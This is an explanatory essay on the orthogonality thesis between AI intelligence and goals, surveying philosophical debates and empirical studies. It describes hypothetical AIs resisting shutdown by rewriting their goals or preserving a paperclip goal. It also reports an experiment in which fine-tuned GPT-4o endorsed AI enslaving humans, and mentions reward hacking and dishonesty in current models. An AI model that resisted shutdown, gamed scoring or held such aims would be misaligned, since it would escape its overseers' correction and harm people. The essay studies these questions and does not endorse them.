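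Even if AIs' goals were statistically independent of their ability, disaster wouldn't necessarily be probable. If 80% of able AIs and 80% of less able ones were benevolent, ability would carry no information about goals, yet most AIs would be benevolent. People who argue from independence to probable disaster usually also assume that an AI's goal is something like a random draw from an enormous space of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. That assumption may be true, but it is a separate claim about how AIs get their goals.

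The strong form doesn't appear in the table because it concerns how complicated each design has to be, but it has some bearing on the numbers. If bad goals came only with crippling blind spots, the cell for able AIs that aren't benevolent would tend to contain few AIs. The strong form rules out that reason for hope, so the numbers depend on what developers want and how well they can get it.

Even an empty cell wouldn't refute the possibility claim, since developers might just never have built anything of that kind.

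### The case against the name

Sasha Cooper made the fullest case against the name in 2022, in the Effective Altruism Forum essay where he accused users of the term of a motte and bailey. The motte is the possibility claim, and he described two baileys. The nearer is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which he found plausible but thought needed its own evidence. The more distant is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so aligned AI is extremely unlikely. He held that arguments about what is possible have virtually no bearing on either bailey.

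Cooper blamed the word for part of the confusion. He looked up two discussions on a statistics question-and-answer site and found that the most popular comments explained "orthogonal" as "not correlated". In geometry, the word means "at right angles". A graph of people's heights against their weights has its axes at right angles, even though taller people tend to be heavier, because the right angle only means that the graph has room for every combination. Bostrom's sentence about "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" makes good sense in the geometric way if the reader stresses "possible". But two pages later he mentioned "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", which a statistician would take to mean the claim that fails in the table above. So Cooper's complaint has some support in the paper that introduced the term. He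 found a similar ambiguity in Stuart Armstrong's later defence of the thesis, but he didn't think that either man had meant to mislead anyone.

It is harder to show that readers were in fact misled. Cooper gave three examples of prominent people who seemed to have taken the thesis to be about likelihood:

- A paper on resilient foods by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues described an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom's essay for it. This is probably his best example, because it treats the thesis as the source of a claim about what the goals will be like.
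- Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, pointed out in a comment that the space of goals is vast and the acceptable part tiny. Without a specific reason to expect success, he asked, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" This is really an argument about who bears the burden of proof, and it relies on the random-draw picture as well as the thesis.
- MacAskill's sentence about an AI's aims doesn't mention orthogonality, at least in the part that Cooper quoted. Cooper himself couldn't remember whether Bostrom's book had made the same claim.

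Cooper also ran two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither strictly implies the other, so Cooper ran a second poll with different wording. In that one, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, but a commenter had said early on that the no-statistical-relationship answer was clearly false, which presumably discouraged people from choosing it. Cooper acknowledged both problems and the tiny samples. His best guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean that intelligence and final goals are independent.

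That range is too wide to be much of an estimate. The polls are better evidence that many people had no settled idea of what the thesis meant, since a change of wording (and one comment) reversed the result. Some replies to Cooper fit this. One reader had believed until then that the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers worried about AI. Another had never thought about the difference between having no known law that links intelligence to motivation and having almost no correlation between them, and said the word "orthogonality" brought perpendicular vectors to mind. A third, who knew the popular books and talks well, had never seen anyone base the case for AI safety on orthogonality alone.

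This last reader also accepted a version of the independence claim. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs one megabyte long, and he was inclined to think that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship among those that count as intelligent. He thought most people would answer differently if asked about the programs that human developers will actually write. This seems right, and it explains much of the confusion, because whether two traits are correlated depends on the population. Nobody selected the programs in the first set for being useful or safe, whereas developers will select the ones in the second set for both, as well as they can. Cooper's leading example of how a strong correlation could arise relied on this kind of selection. Nearly all software engineers would prefer not to wipe out the world, so if friendly motivations turn out to be about as easy to build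 as any others, they will mostly build friendly AIs.

Critics can easily see a motte and bailey where there isn't quite one, as another reply to Cooper shows. The commenter quoted a summary that Yudkowsky had written for the economist Bryan Caplan. In it, Yudkowsky listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem to be solved. The commenter objected that we can't infer from this whether AI is likely to be aligned, and borrowed a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle build cars to pursue any goal, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the cars on the road. Someone else then pointed out that Yudkowsky had gone straight on to mention "further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve", and the commenter admitted to not having seen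 that.

Caplan accepted that AIs had a non-trivial chance of being dangerous, but only because he expected governments to make some of them dangerous on purpose. He and Yudkowsky agreed about what was possible but disagreed about whether dangerous goals would arise by accident, a question that orthogonality doesn't help answer.

A different term may not solve the problem. Several people in the same discussion asked instead whether AI would be misaligned "by default", but two of them used that phrase in senses that differ about as much as the readings of "orthogonality". One meant that an AI picked at random would probably be misaligned, and the other meant that AI would be misaligned if developers carried on as usual.

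### True and useless, or useful and implausible?

Six years before Cooper, Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, had raised a similar objection on Arbital. His worry was that the thesis is true but useless when people defend it and useful but implausible when they try to get it to do some work, and that they may not notice the switch. He asked readers to consider whether arbitrarily powerful agents could exist that

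1. have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea,
2. want as many paperclips as possible,
3. want as much phlogiston as possible (phlogiston being a substance that early chemists wrongly believed in),
4. can't reflect on themselves, or
5. share humanity's values.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis had told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals. He argued that there may then be many other restrictions on what counts, which nobody has discovered yet. The thesis is probably false if "goal" means anything that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude. If it means whatever goals powerful agents can in fact have, the thesis is true by definition and distracts people from finding out what those goals are. A restriction might arise when an agent learns more about the world. An agent that wants phlogiston has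 a problem once it learns from chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist, and Geraschenko wondered whether a paperclip maximiser might likewise become flexible about what a paperclip is once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

Yudkowsky replied that excluding circular preferences removes nothing he needed from the thesis, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible. He admitted that a common argument for the thesis, based on the size of the space of possible minds, proves too much if taken as the whole case. He valued it for changing people's expectations, because in a space that large, a claim that all AIs have some property has many chances to be wrong, and a claim that at least one does has many chances to be right. He said the later arguments on the page apply to stable goals and don't support circular ones.

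Geraschenko replied that arguing from the size of the space is like claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". None does, because a theorem rules it out. He thought a similar theorem probably links high intelligence to restrictions on goals. He agreed that it is unreasonable to think all AIs must end up with the same goals, but pointed out that this isn't the only alternative to orthogonality.

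Yudkowsky is more convincing on the narrow question. A few excluded goals don't matter much to a thesis about "more or less any" goal, and the possibility of a theorem that nobody has found is a weak reason to doubt it. Geraschenko's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. He concluded that the arguments don't establish the thesis "for agents we ought to care about", and the explainer later more or less concedes the point. It describes a separate claim, *implementation dependence*, as the core of the policy argument. This is the claim that the methods people could actually use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both aligned and misaligned systems. Establishing it requires looking at how developers build AI, because the number of possible minds doesn't show what those methods would produce.

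The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the same kind of objection more bluntly. In a passage that *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* responds to, Belrose called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". Belrose considered it trivial if it means that certain combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and false if it is a claim about how probable they are. Belrose also accused Bostrom of a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy" in two chapters of *Superintelligence*, and argued that without the fallacy he would have had little need to bring up such a weak thesis.

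In the disputed passage of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom does give a reason for going from possible to likely, which is that simple goals are easier to build. He first writes that because of orthogonality we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will value things like curiosity or kindness. He then says that it is "technically a lot easier" to build one that only wants to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and infers that the first superintelligence might end up with a "random or reductionistic" goal of this kind if nobody works to prevent it. Someone who defended him against Belrose on these grounds still thought that his reason was wrong, and that he deserved part of the blame because he could have warned readers about the fallacy of going straight from possible to likely and didn't.

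Newer writing on AI risk gives a very different reason for expecting danger. *Orthogonality*, on the website accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that the preferences which today's training methods instil most easily are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". Bostrom expected danger because simple goals are easy to build, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it because training easily produces complicated goals. These claims can't both be true of the same systems, yet all three writers accept the orthogonality thesis, which is fairly strong evidence that the thesis contributes nothing to this part of the argument. *Orthogonality* also says that the point about training "isn't related to the orthogonality thesis".

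### What the defenders actually claimed

When Bostrom introduced the thesis, he wrote "more or less any" goal to allow for possible exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not be able to hold complex goals, since those need memory. A system may also need some processing power to count as having goals at all, because goals have to connect with how it makes decisions. And a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

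Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. So the thesis leaves open how hard it would be to make either a paperclip maximiser or a friendly AI. Bostrom did say in the same paper that simple goals like making paperclips would be easier to build than human-like values, but he didn't derive this from the thesis.

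Bostrom also listed ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in statistical independence. If its designers are competent, one can predict that it will pursue the goal they chose. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. So if designers were competent and well-meaning, Bostrom would have expected something like the first table. Cooper is right that "independence" was a bad choice of word, but the rest of the paper makes it fairly clear that Bostrom didn't mean statistical independence.

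Yudkowsky's explainer is more explicit about the limits. He writes that the thesis matters because two other propositions depend on it: that people can build a nice AI, and that they can also fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". People who cite the thesis tend to forget the first proposition, which is good news. A commenter on the reply to Belrose observed that an optimist could use the thesis as a reason to rush ahead with AI development, because if an AI can have any goal, you "just" need to build one that wants to improve the world.

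Defenders can also agree that the thesis is trivial and say it was always meant to be obvious. One reply to Belrose called it "extremely-obvious-from-my-perspective" while noting that some people still disagree. The purpose of the thesis is to counter the common intuition that a really intelligent machine would reject a pointless goal. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. That person wouldn't give up because cubes are boring, and neither would a machine that simply took whatever actions it calculated would get the most cubes.

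Yudkowsky once had this intuition himself. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* recalls an early document in which he argued, roughly, for building a superintelligence as soon as possible because it could work out the meaning of life and achieve it. He later abandoned the argument, partly through thinking about orthogonality. Others still share the intuition. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and act on them, and it gives the thesis about even odds. The thesis can't be entirely trivial if serious people reject it, although it might be trivial to anyone who already accepts it.

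Some commenters on the reply to Belrose thought this left the thesis with only a historical use. One wrote that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1, so it can't justify drastic measures. Another pointed out that the space of possible designs also contains agents whose goals drift, agents that let people correct their goals, and systems with no goals at all. Anyone who argues from what is possible should count those too. People tend to mention the thesis and then imagine an agent with one fixed goal, but the thesis gives no more reason to expect that agent than any of the others.

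### How much of this is about words?

Cooper, Belrose and Yudkowsky all accept that a very intelligent agent with strange goals is possible, and that this doesn't make one likely. They mostly disagree about whether other people have confused possibility with likelihood, and about who is responsible for the confusion.

The argument continued in April 2026, when *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* appeared on LessWrong. The essay concedes what it calls logical orthogonality, the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. But it rejects *empirical orthogonality*, the view that "arbitrary dumb goals" remain the plausible end point after AIs go through realistic training, competition and self-modification. Several readers objected that no one believed this, or at least that it wasn't the orthogonality thesis. One said it was "trivially false"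 that all goals are equally likely to emerge when minds grow in competition with one another. The author replied that if nobody had ever held the view, they should all record that on the wiki to prevent further confusion.

The essay's title caused some of the misunderstanding, because "strong" there refers to a claim about which goals will survive, whereas Yudkowsky's strong form is about how complicated an agent has to be. But there was also a real disagreement. Another reader, who thought the essay had attacked a straw man, agreed that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence pursuing a worthless goal, and only wanted to keep that statement separate from the thesis because it takes many further arguments to support. The essay's author disagrees with that reader about what to expect from advanced AI, and would do so whatever name they used.

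The name is misleading, though mainly to people who meet it without the definition. It suggests a statistical fact to anyone who knows a little statistics, and Bostrom's talk of independence made this worse. "Possibility thesis" would have been duller but less likely to mislead. Changing the name now would probably prevent some bad arguments in conversation, but people who already understood the thesis wouldn't change their estimate of the danger.

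The strong form is an exception, because people who understand it still disagree about whether it is true. Belrose thinks it is plainly false for systems that learn from data, since the data needed to instil some goals is much harder to get. Someone replied that this affects how competently an AI pursues a goal more than whether it can have the goal. In the comments on the explainer, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that his 99% confidence was far too high. They had first interpreted the claim differently. Yudkowsky meant that a paperclip maximiser could think about 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, while Christiano had assumed that the gap in efficiency would have to shrink towards zero as the agents became more sophisticated. Even if the claim required the paperclip maximiser to be only half as efficient as its rivals, Christiano thought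 99% was too high, though he would then have called the claim very likely. The possibility that orthogonality might fail didn't reassure him, because he expected that if some goals are incompatible with great intelligence, human values are much more likely to be among them than paperclips.

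## Can intelligence and goals really be separated?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often start with David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining gives you a reason to take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. If motivation works like this, a machine could learn every fact and still want only paperclips, because none of those facts would give it a new desire.

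Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom thought the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. Even if learning that an act is wrong gives any agent some motivation not to do it, an agent with a strong enough desire for paperclips could make them anyway.

Yudkowsky's explainer, *Orthogonality thesis*, relies even less on Hume. It observes that "how many paperclips would this action produce?" and "which action would produce the most?" are both factual questions. A machine that answers them and then takes the action that produces the most paperclips has no mistaken views about ethics, because it never considered what is good. So a person can accept orthogonality and still believe in objective moral truths. But the argument assumes that a mind can become very intelligent using only such questions, which is roughly what the critics deny.

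The argument from the enormous number of possible minds doesn't help much here, because a strict rule can still hold across a large space, as Geraschenko showed with a comparison to prime numbers.

The Gandhi-pill argument is about whether an intelligent agent would keep a strange goal. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he opposes murder now and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to be changed so that it cared about people for the same reason. This is a good reason to expect an intelligent agent to protect a goal it already has, but it doesn't show that an agent could become intelligent with a strange goal. The argument also applies only to changes that the agent can foresee and prevent, and a neural network in training doesn't normally choose how its developers adjust it.

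### Armstrong's construction

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong tried to show how agents with strange goals could come to exist. He first admitted that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he excluded goals such as wanting to be stupid. He also excluded goals too complex for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claimed that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

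Armstrong started with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward its designer specifies. The description works for any reward signal, so orthogonality holds for AIXI, but no computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagined giving an impossible, AIXI-like being some goal G and the task of designing an agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the being could succeed, such an agent is possible.

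Someone who thinks that no effective agent could have goal G must also say that every attempt to build one would fail, even if a human society with vast resources and a strong motive worked on it for a million years. They must say that no kind of training or evolution could produce such an agent, and that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G couldn't organise itself to do so.

Armstrong acknowledged that these claims all follow from the original denial, so they make it look more extreme but aren't independent evidence against it. The claim about the rich society is the most persuasive, because people have organised themselves around some very odd goals. A critic could reply that people who make paperclips for a living want the money, so paperclips are only an instrumental goal for them.

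Armstrong answered this by pointing out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He then imagined a machine that contains both the gunman and the worker. One part, which can be quite simple, measures progress towards G and rewards or punishes the other part, which does the thinking. The machine as a whole then pursues G, and it makes little difference to anyone in its way which part has G as its own goal.

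His best argument about superintelligence involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If an oracle were connected to a human-level AI with some goal G, the human-level AI could ask which of its options would do most for G, and then take that option. Together they would behave like a superintelligence with goal G. So if no superintelligence could have that goal, nobody could build an oracle either. That would be strange, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and this ability would have to disappear whenever someone used it for the wrong purpose.

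Armstrong described two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people might build: *convergence*, in which all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals, and *incompleteness*, in which some large categories of goals would be out of reach. He thought convergence very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, and all their attempts would have to fail. He was less confident about ruling out incompleteness, and said his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. He thought the thesis was relevant to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

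### Do both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense?

Müller and Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis is true of intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. Their objection is that the argument for AI risk needs a broader sense elsewhere. Let *instrumental* intelligence (i) be skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, and let *general* intelligence (g) be the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to reflect on one's goals. As they reconstruct it, the argument goes:

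1. Superintelligent$_g$ AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

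If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the second premise is that a mind far better than ours at every kind of thinking could have any goal. But people sometimes reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad, and change them. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superior mind couldn't do the same.

If it is instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the first premise instead. Programs like AlphaZero are far better than people at winning board games, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon think this takes more than instrumental intelligence. They ask why a vastly improved program would be able to work out that killing all humans would help it win, but never have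 the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defended the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replying that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. When the Go program considers off switches, or robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, it is still searching for ways to win, but among more options than a program limited to moves on the board.

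He agreed that a superintelligent program could think about ethics, since it could think about anything that people can. But intelligence also helps a mind avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", then nothing matters more than winning, and the program is right to reject the idea that something does. If "worse" instead means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments", the program could work out that killing everyone would be worse and still have no reason to care.

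Häggström also asked what would happen if a machine did reflect on its final goal. It would need a standard to compare that goal with another, and its only standard comes from its present goal. So a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above that standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so can't really have been a paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

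Häggström seems to be right on the narrow point about validity. To escape human control, a machine would have to be better than people at skills like planning, prediction and persuasion, which are all instrumental. AlphaZero is harmless because its domain is so narrow, and that domain could be made much broader without giving it a conscience. But that leaves open whether a mind with all these skills would also respond to moral reasons.

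### Would it discover morality?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Some of them argue that a superintelligence would discover these moral truths and act on them. It would have to master mathematics, whose truths nobody can see or touch. If it can discover that there is no largest prime number, they reason, it should also be able to discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the orthogonality thesis in its practical form, finds it odd that in the usual story the machine masters human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never uses any of it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't consider it trivial.

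Häggström showed that this objection depends on three claims: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims, and many moral realists reject the third because they think a person can know what is right and not be moved by it.

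The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that the machine would learn moral truths, though perhaps less than it seems to. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to correct its sums, because errors in them mean fewer paperclips, but a mistake about ethics doesn't affect anything it cares about. A realist can fairly reply that human reasoning evolved for practical purposes and still led people to number theory. But even if the machine learned moral truths, it might not act on them.

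In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about how much it will hurt or who will suffer. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational, and some realists infer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognize that a goal as arbitrary as his is irrational. A critic could reasonably object that the example doesn't support this inference. The man makes no factual mistake and his plans fit his preferences, so more intelligence in Bostrom's sense wouldn't correct his preference. If anything, the example suggests that an agent could be extremely intelligent and still have absurd goals.

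A realist could insist that nobody with such goals deserves to be called intelligent. *Orthogonality thesis* replies that the word makes no practical difference. A machine that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, is equally powerful whether or not people call it intelligent.

Even if the realists are right, people might not like what a superintelligence discovers about morality. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction might be the best outcome ethically. So the moral realist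 objection is a reason to worry less about AI only to the extent that one believes both the Tall Order and that morality favours human survival.

### Bargains, competition and changing concepts

A machine's goals might also depend on its intelligence for reasons unrelated to morality. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change. This serves its original goal, because a machine that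 survives with mixed goals will make more paperclips than one that gets turned off.

A less intelligent machine wouldn't have thought of changing its goal this way, so the machine's final goal now depends on its intelligence. The strategy works only if the machine cares how others treat it, expects the change to serve its old goal, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Miller and colleagues think that fierce competition among many AIs could push them all towards nearly the same goals, those that helped them survive by influencing one another.

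Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. This thesis is different from Yudkowsky's strong form. They don't dispute the weak version, that for almost any goal and level of intelligence there is *some* environment where the two are compatible. They made this clearer when they published the paper in December 2020 and added the word "Strong" to its title.

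The example is least relevant to the scenario that worried Bostrom most. Miller and colleagues say that the thesis applies in full to an AI that is far more powerful than everything around it and so has no need to bargain. An AI might reach that position through an intelligence explosion. The example also depends on the reasoning in the Gandhi-pill argument, since the machine changes its goal only because doing so serves its old goal.

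The philosopher Nick Land thinks competition favours one goal, intelligence itself. He holds that survival, resources and self-improvement, which Bostrom treated as means to other ends, are the only final goals that matter in the long run. He also proposed a different pill for Gandhi, one that makes him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee unless he takes it. Land thinks this is the real dilemma, and that the original story avoids it by letting Gandhi know exactly what the pill will do.

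*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on Land's view by arguing that a paperclip maximiser would be at a disadvantage against a rival that values intelligence for its own sake. As the maximiser learns more physics, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new picture of the world. It must also resist any change to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The rival has neither burden and should eventually win. The essay gives examples of evidence that would count against this argument, such as AIs with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating AIs that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

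The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser would also pursue intelligence for as long as intelligence helped it make paperclips. Competition selects agents by their behaviour, so if two agents behave the same way for a billion years, it won't favour either one, even if only one plans to make paperclips at the end. The original argument therefore depends on how many resources an agent needs to remember what a paperclip is. Nobody has measured this, but the amount seems tiny compared with the resources needed to run a solar system. One commenter also pointed out that ants have been enormously successful by fitting their environments closely, without being sophisticated.

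An AI that won early might escape competition altogether, which the essay calls the real crux. It answers that an AI with no rivals would still need to think hard to keep control. That may be true, but an AI could need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. Even if Land is right, an AI devoted to intelligence would have no particular reason to keep people alive.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, takes a position between Land's and Yudkowsky's. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that goals neither stay fixed nor all converge as intelligence grows, because beliefs and values are too closely connected for learning to change one without changing the other.

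One of the arguments for this is mathematical. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the world is in state $w$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much the agent values the result of taking the action in that state. Suppose Ann thinks that the chance of rain is 1/3. She values having an umbrella at 4 if it rains and at −1 if it doesn't, because she has to carry it. The expected value of taking it is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. Bob thinks that the chance of rain is 1/2 but values everything that happens in the rain half as much as Ann does. For him the umbrella is worth 2/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. Bob's total for any action will always be three quarters of Ann's, so they will always make the same choices. An observer who sees only those choices can't tell what either of them believes and what they value.

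This argument isn't decisive, because one could learn a lot about Ann's and Bob's beliefs by asking them for a weather forecast. Taylor doesn't rank it as the strongest either. A more worrying argument is that agents express their goals in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. "Paperclip" is a useful category for a mind at roughly human level, but perhaps not for one that thinks directly in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into new concepts. If this argument is right, it counts against Yudkowsky's strong form, because some goals would be harder than others for an intelligent agent to keep. It would also be a problem for anyone who wants to give an AI lasting human values.

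### Does intelligence need values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work without values. No agent can consider everything it might do. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals cope because evolution has made them notice what matters for survival and ignore most of the rest. Animals pick out dangers and opportunities by sight, and a bitter taste is both unpleasant and a prediction of poison. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that an agent with a single rigid goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

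He thinks that large language models avoid the problem in a similar way. They learn which continuations of human writing are plausible, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If you asked one to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it might invent new materials, but he says there is zero chance it would suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

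Heylighen's argument from search proves less than he wants. Checking every possibility would be just as impossible for an agent that wanted to help people as for one that wanted paperclips. Chess programs can't examine $10^{88}$ sequences either, yet they beat every human player because they have good ways of telling which moves are relevant *to winning at chess*. An intelligent agent does need some way to decide what deserves its attention, but the argument doesn't show that it must be a humane one.

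His claim about language models is more interesting because it concerns the systems that companies build. Models trained on human writing may well pick up human values by default, and researchers can test whether they keep those values.

### The evidence from trained models

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested how easily a model's apparent values can change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

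The experiment supports the claim that high ability is compatible with bad goals, at least if a model's answers are some evidence of its goals. A small amount of training changed a capable model's apparent values considerably, but the model could still write fluently and produce code. This also shows how weak Heylighen's default can be. But the experiment doesn't fit the idea that developers can set a model's goals however they like, because the researchers trained the model to do one bad thing and it began doing many others too.

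In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues looked for value systems in language models. They described 500 outcomes in words, repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, and calculated the set of values that best predicted the answers. Less capable models often had circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but in the largest models the chance of finding such a circle was below 1%. More capable models also tended to agree with one another more. They had some preferences that no developer would have chosen on purpose. GPT-4o, for example, valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones.

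These results are evidence that intelligence and goals are not statistically independent. They fit Taylor's view that more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences. But the models may agree with one another mainly because their developers trained them on much of the same text, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence of how intelligence affects goals. A model's choice between two sentences may also be a poor guide to what it would do.

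In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. The graphs are "fake" because they show his impressions rather than data. He adds that alignment hasn't improved fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) remain unsolved.

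If Barak is right, the independence claim is false for recent models because the more intelligent ones tend to behave better, although the possibility claim still stands. But intelligence may not have caused the better behavior. Developers were working on ability and alignment at the same time, so newer models have benefited from more alignment research as well as more computing power.

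## Would self-improving AI speed up or slow down?

Good's inference leaves open how much better each new machine would be than the last, and how long it would take to design. Suppose one machine designs another that is 10% better, which designs another that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Anyone who calls the process an explosion is claiming that each improvement helps with the next by more than enough to offset the added difficulty.

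In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{resistance to improvement}}$$

Nick Bostrom describes the rate of AI improvement as a fraction: "optimization power", the effort put into improving the AI, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Once AI does most of the design work, the effort grows as the AI gets better. Resistance probably grows too, because engineers tend to find the easy improvements first. The fraction doesn't show which grows faster, so predicting whether improvement will speed up or slow down requires estimates of both.

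### A model with two unknowns

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. Then a common model says that

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much extra AI effort helps, $\beta$ is how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves, and $k$ sets the overall pace. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect $\lambda$ to be somewhat below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the equation from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. The important step is that when the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who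 go back to work on the software.

Suppose the first doubling of $S$ takes 12 months. What happens next depends on $\lambda - \beta$.

| $\lambda - \beta$ | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, ... | about 70 months |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, ... | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, ... | about 242 months |

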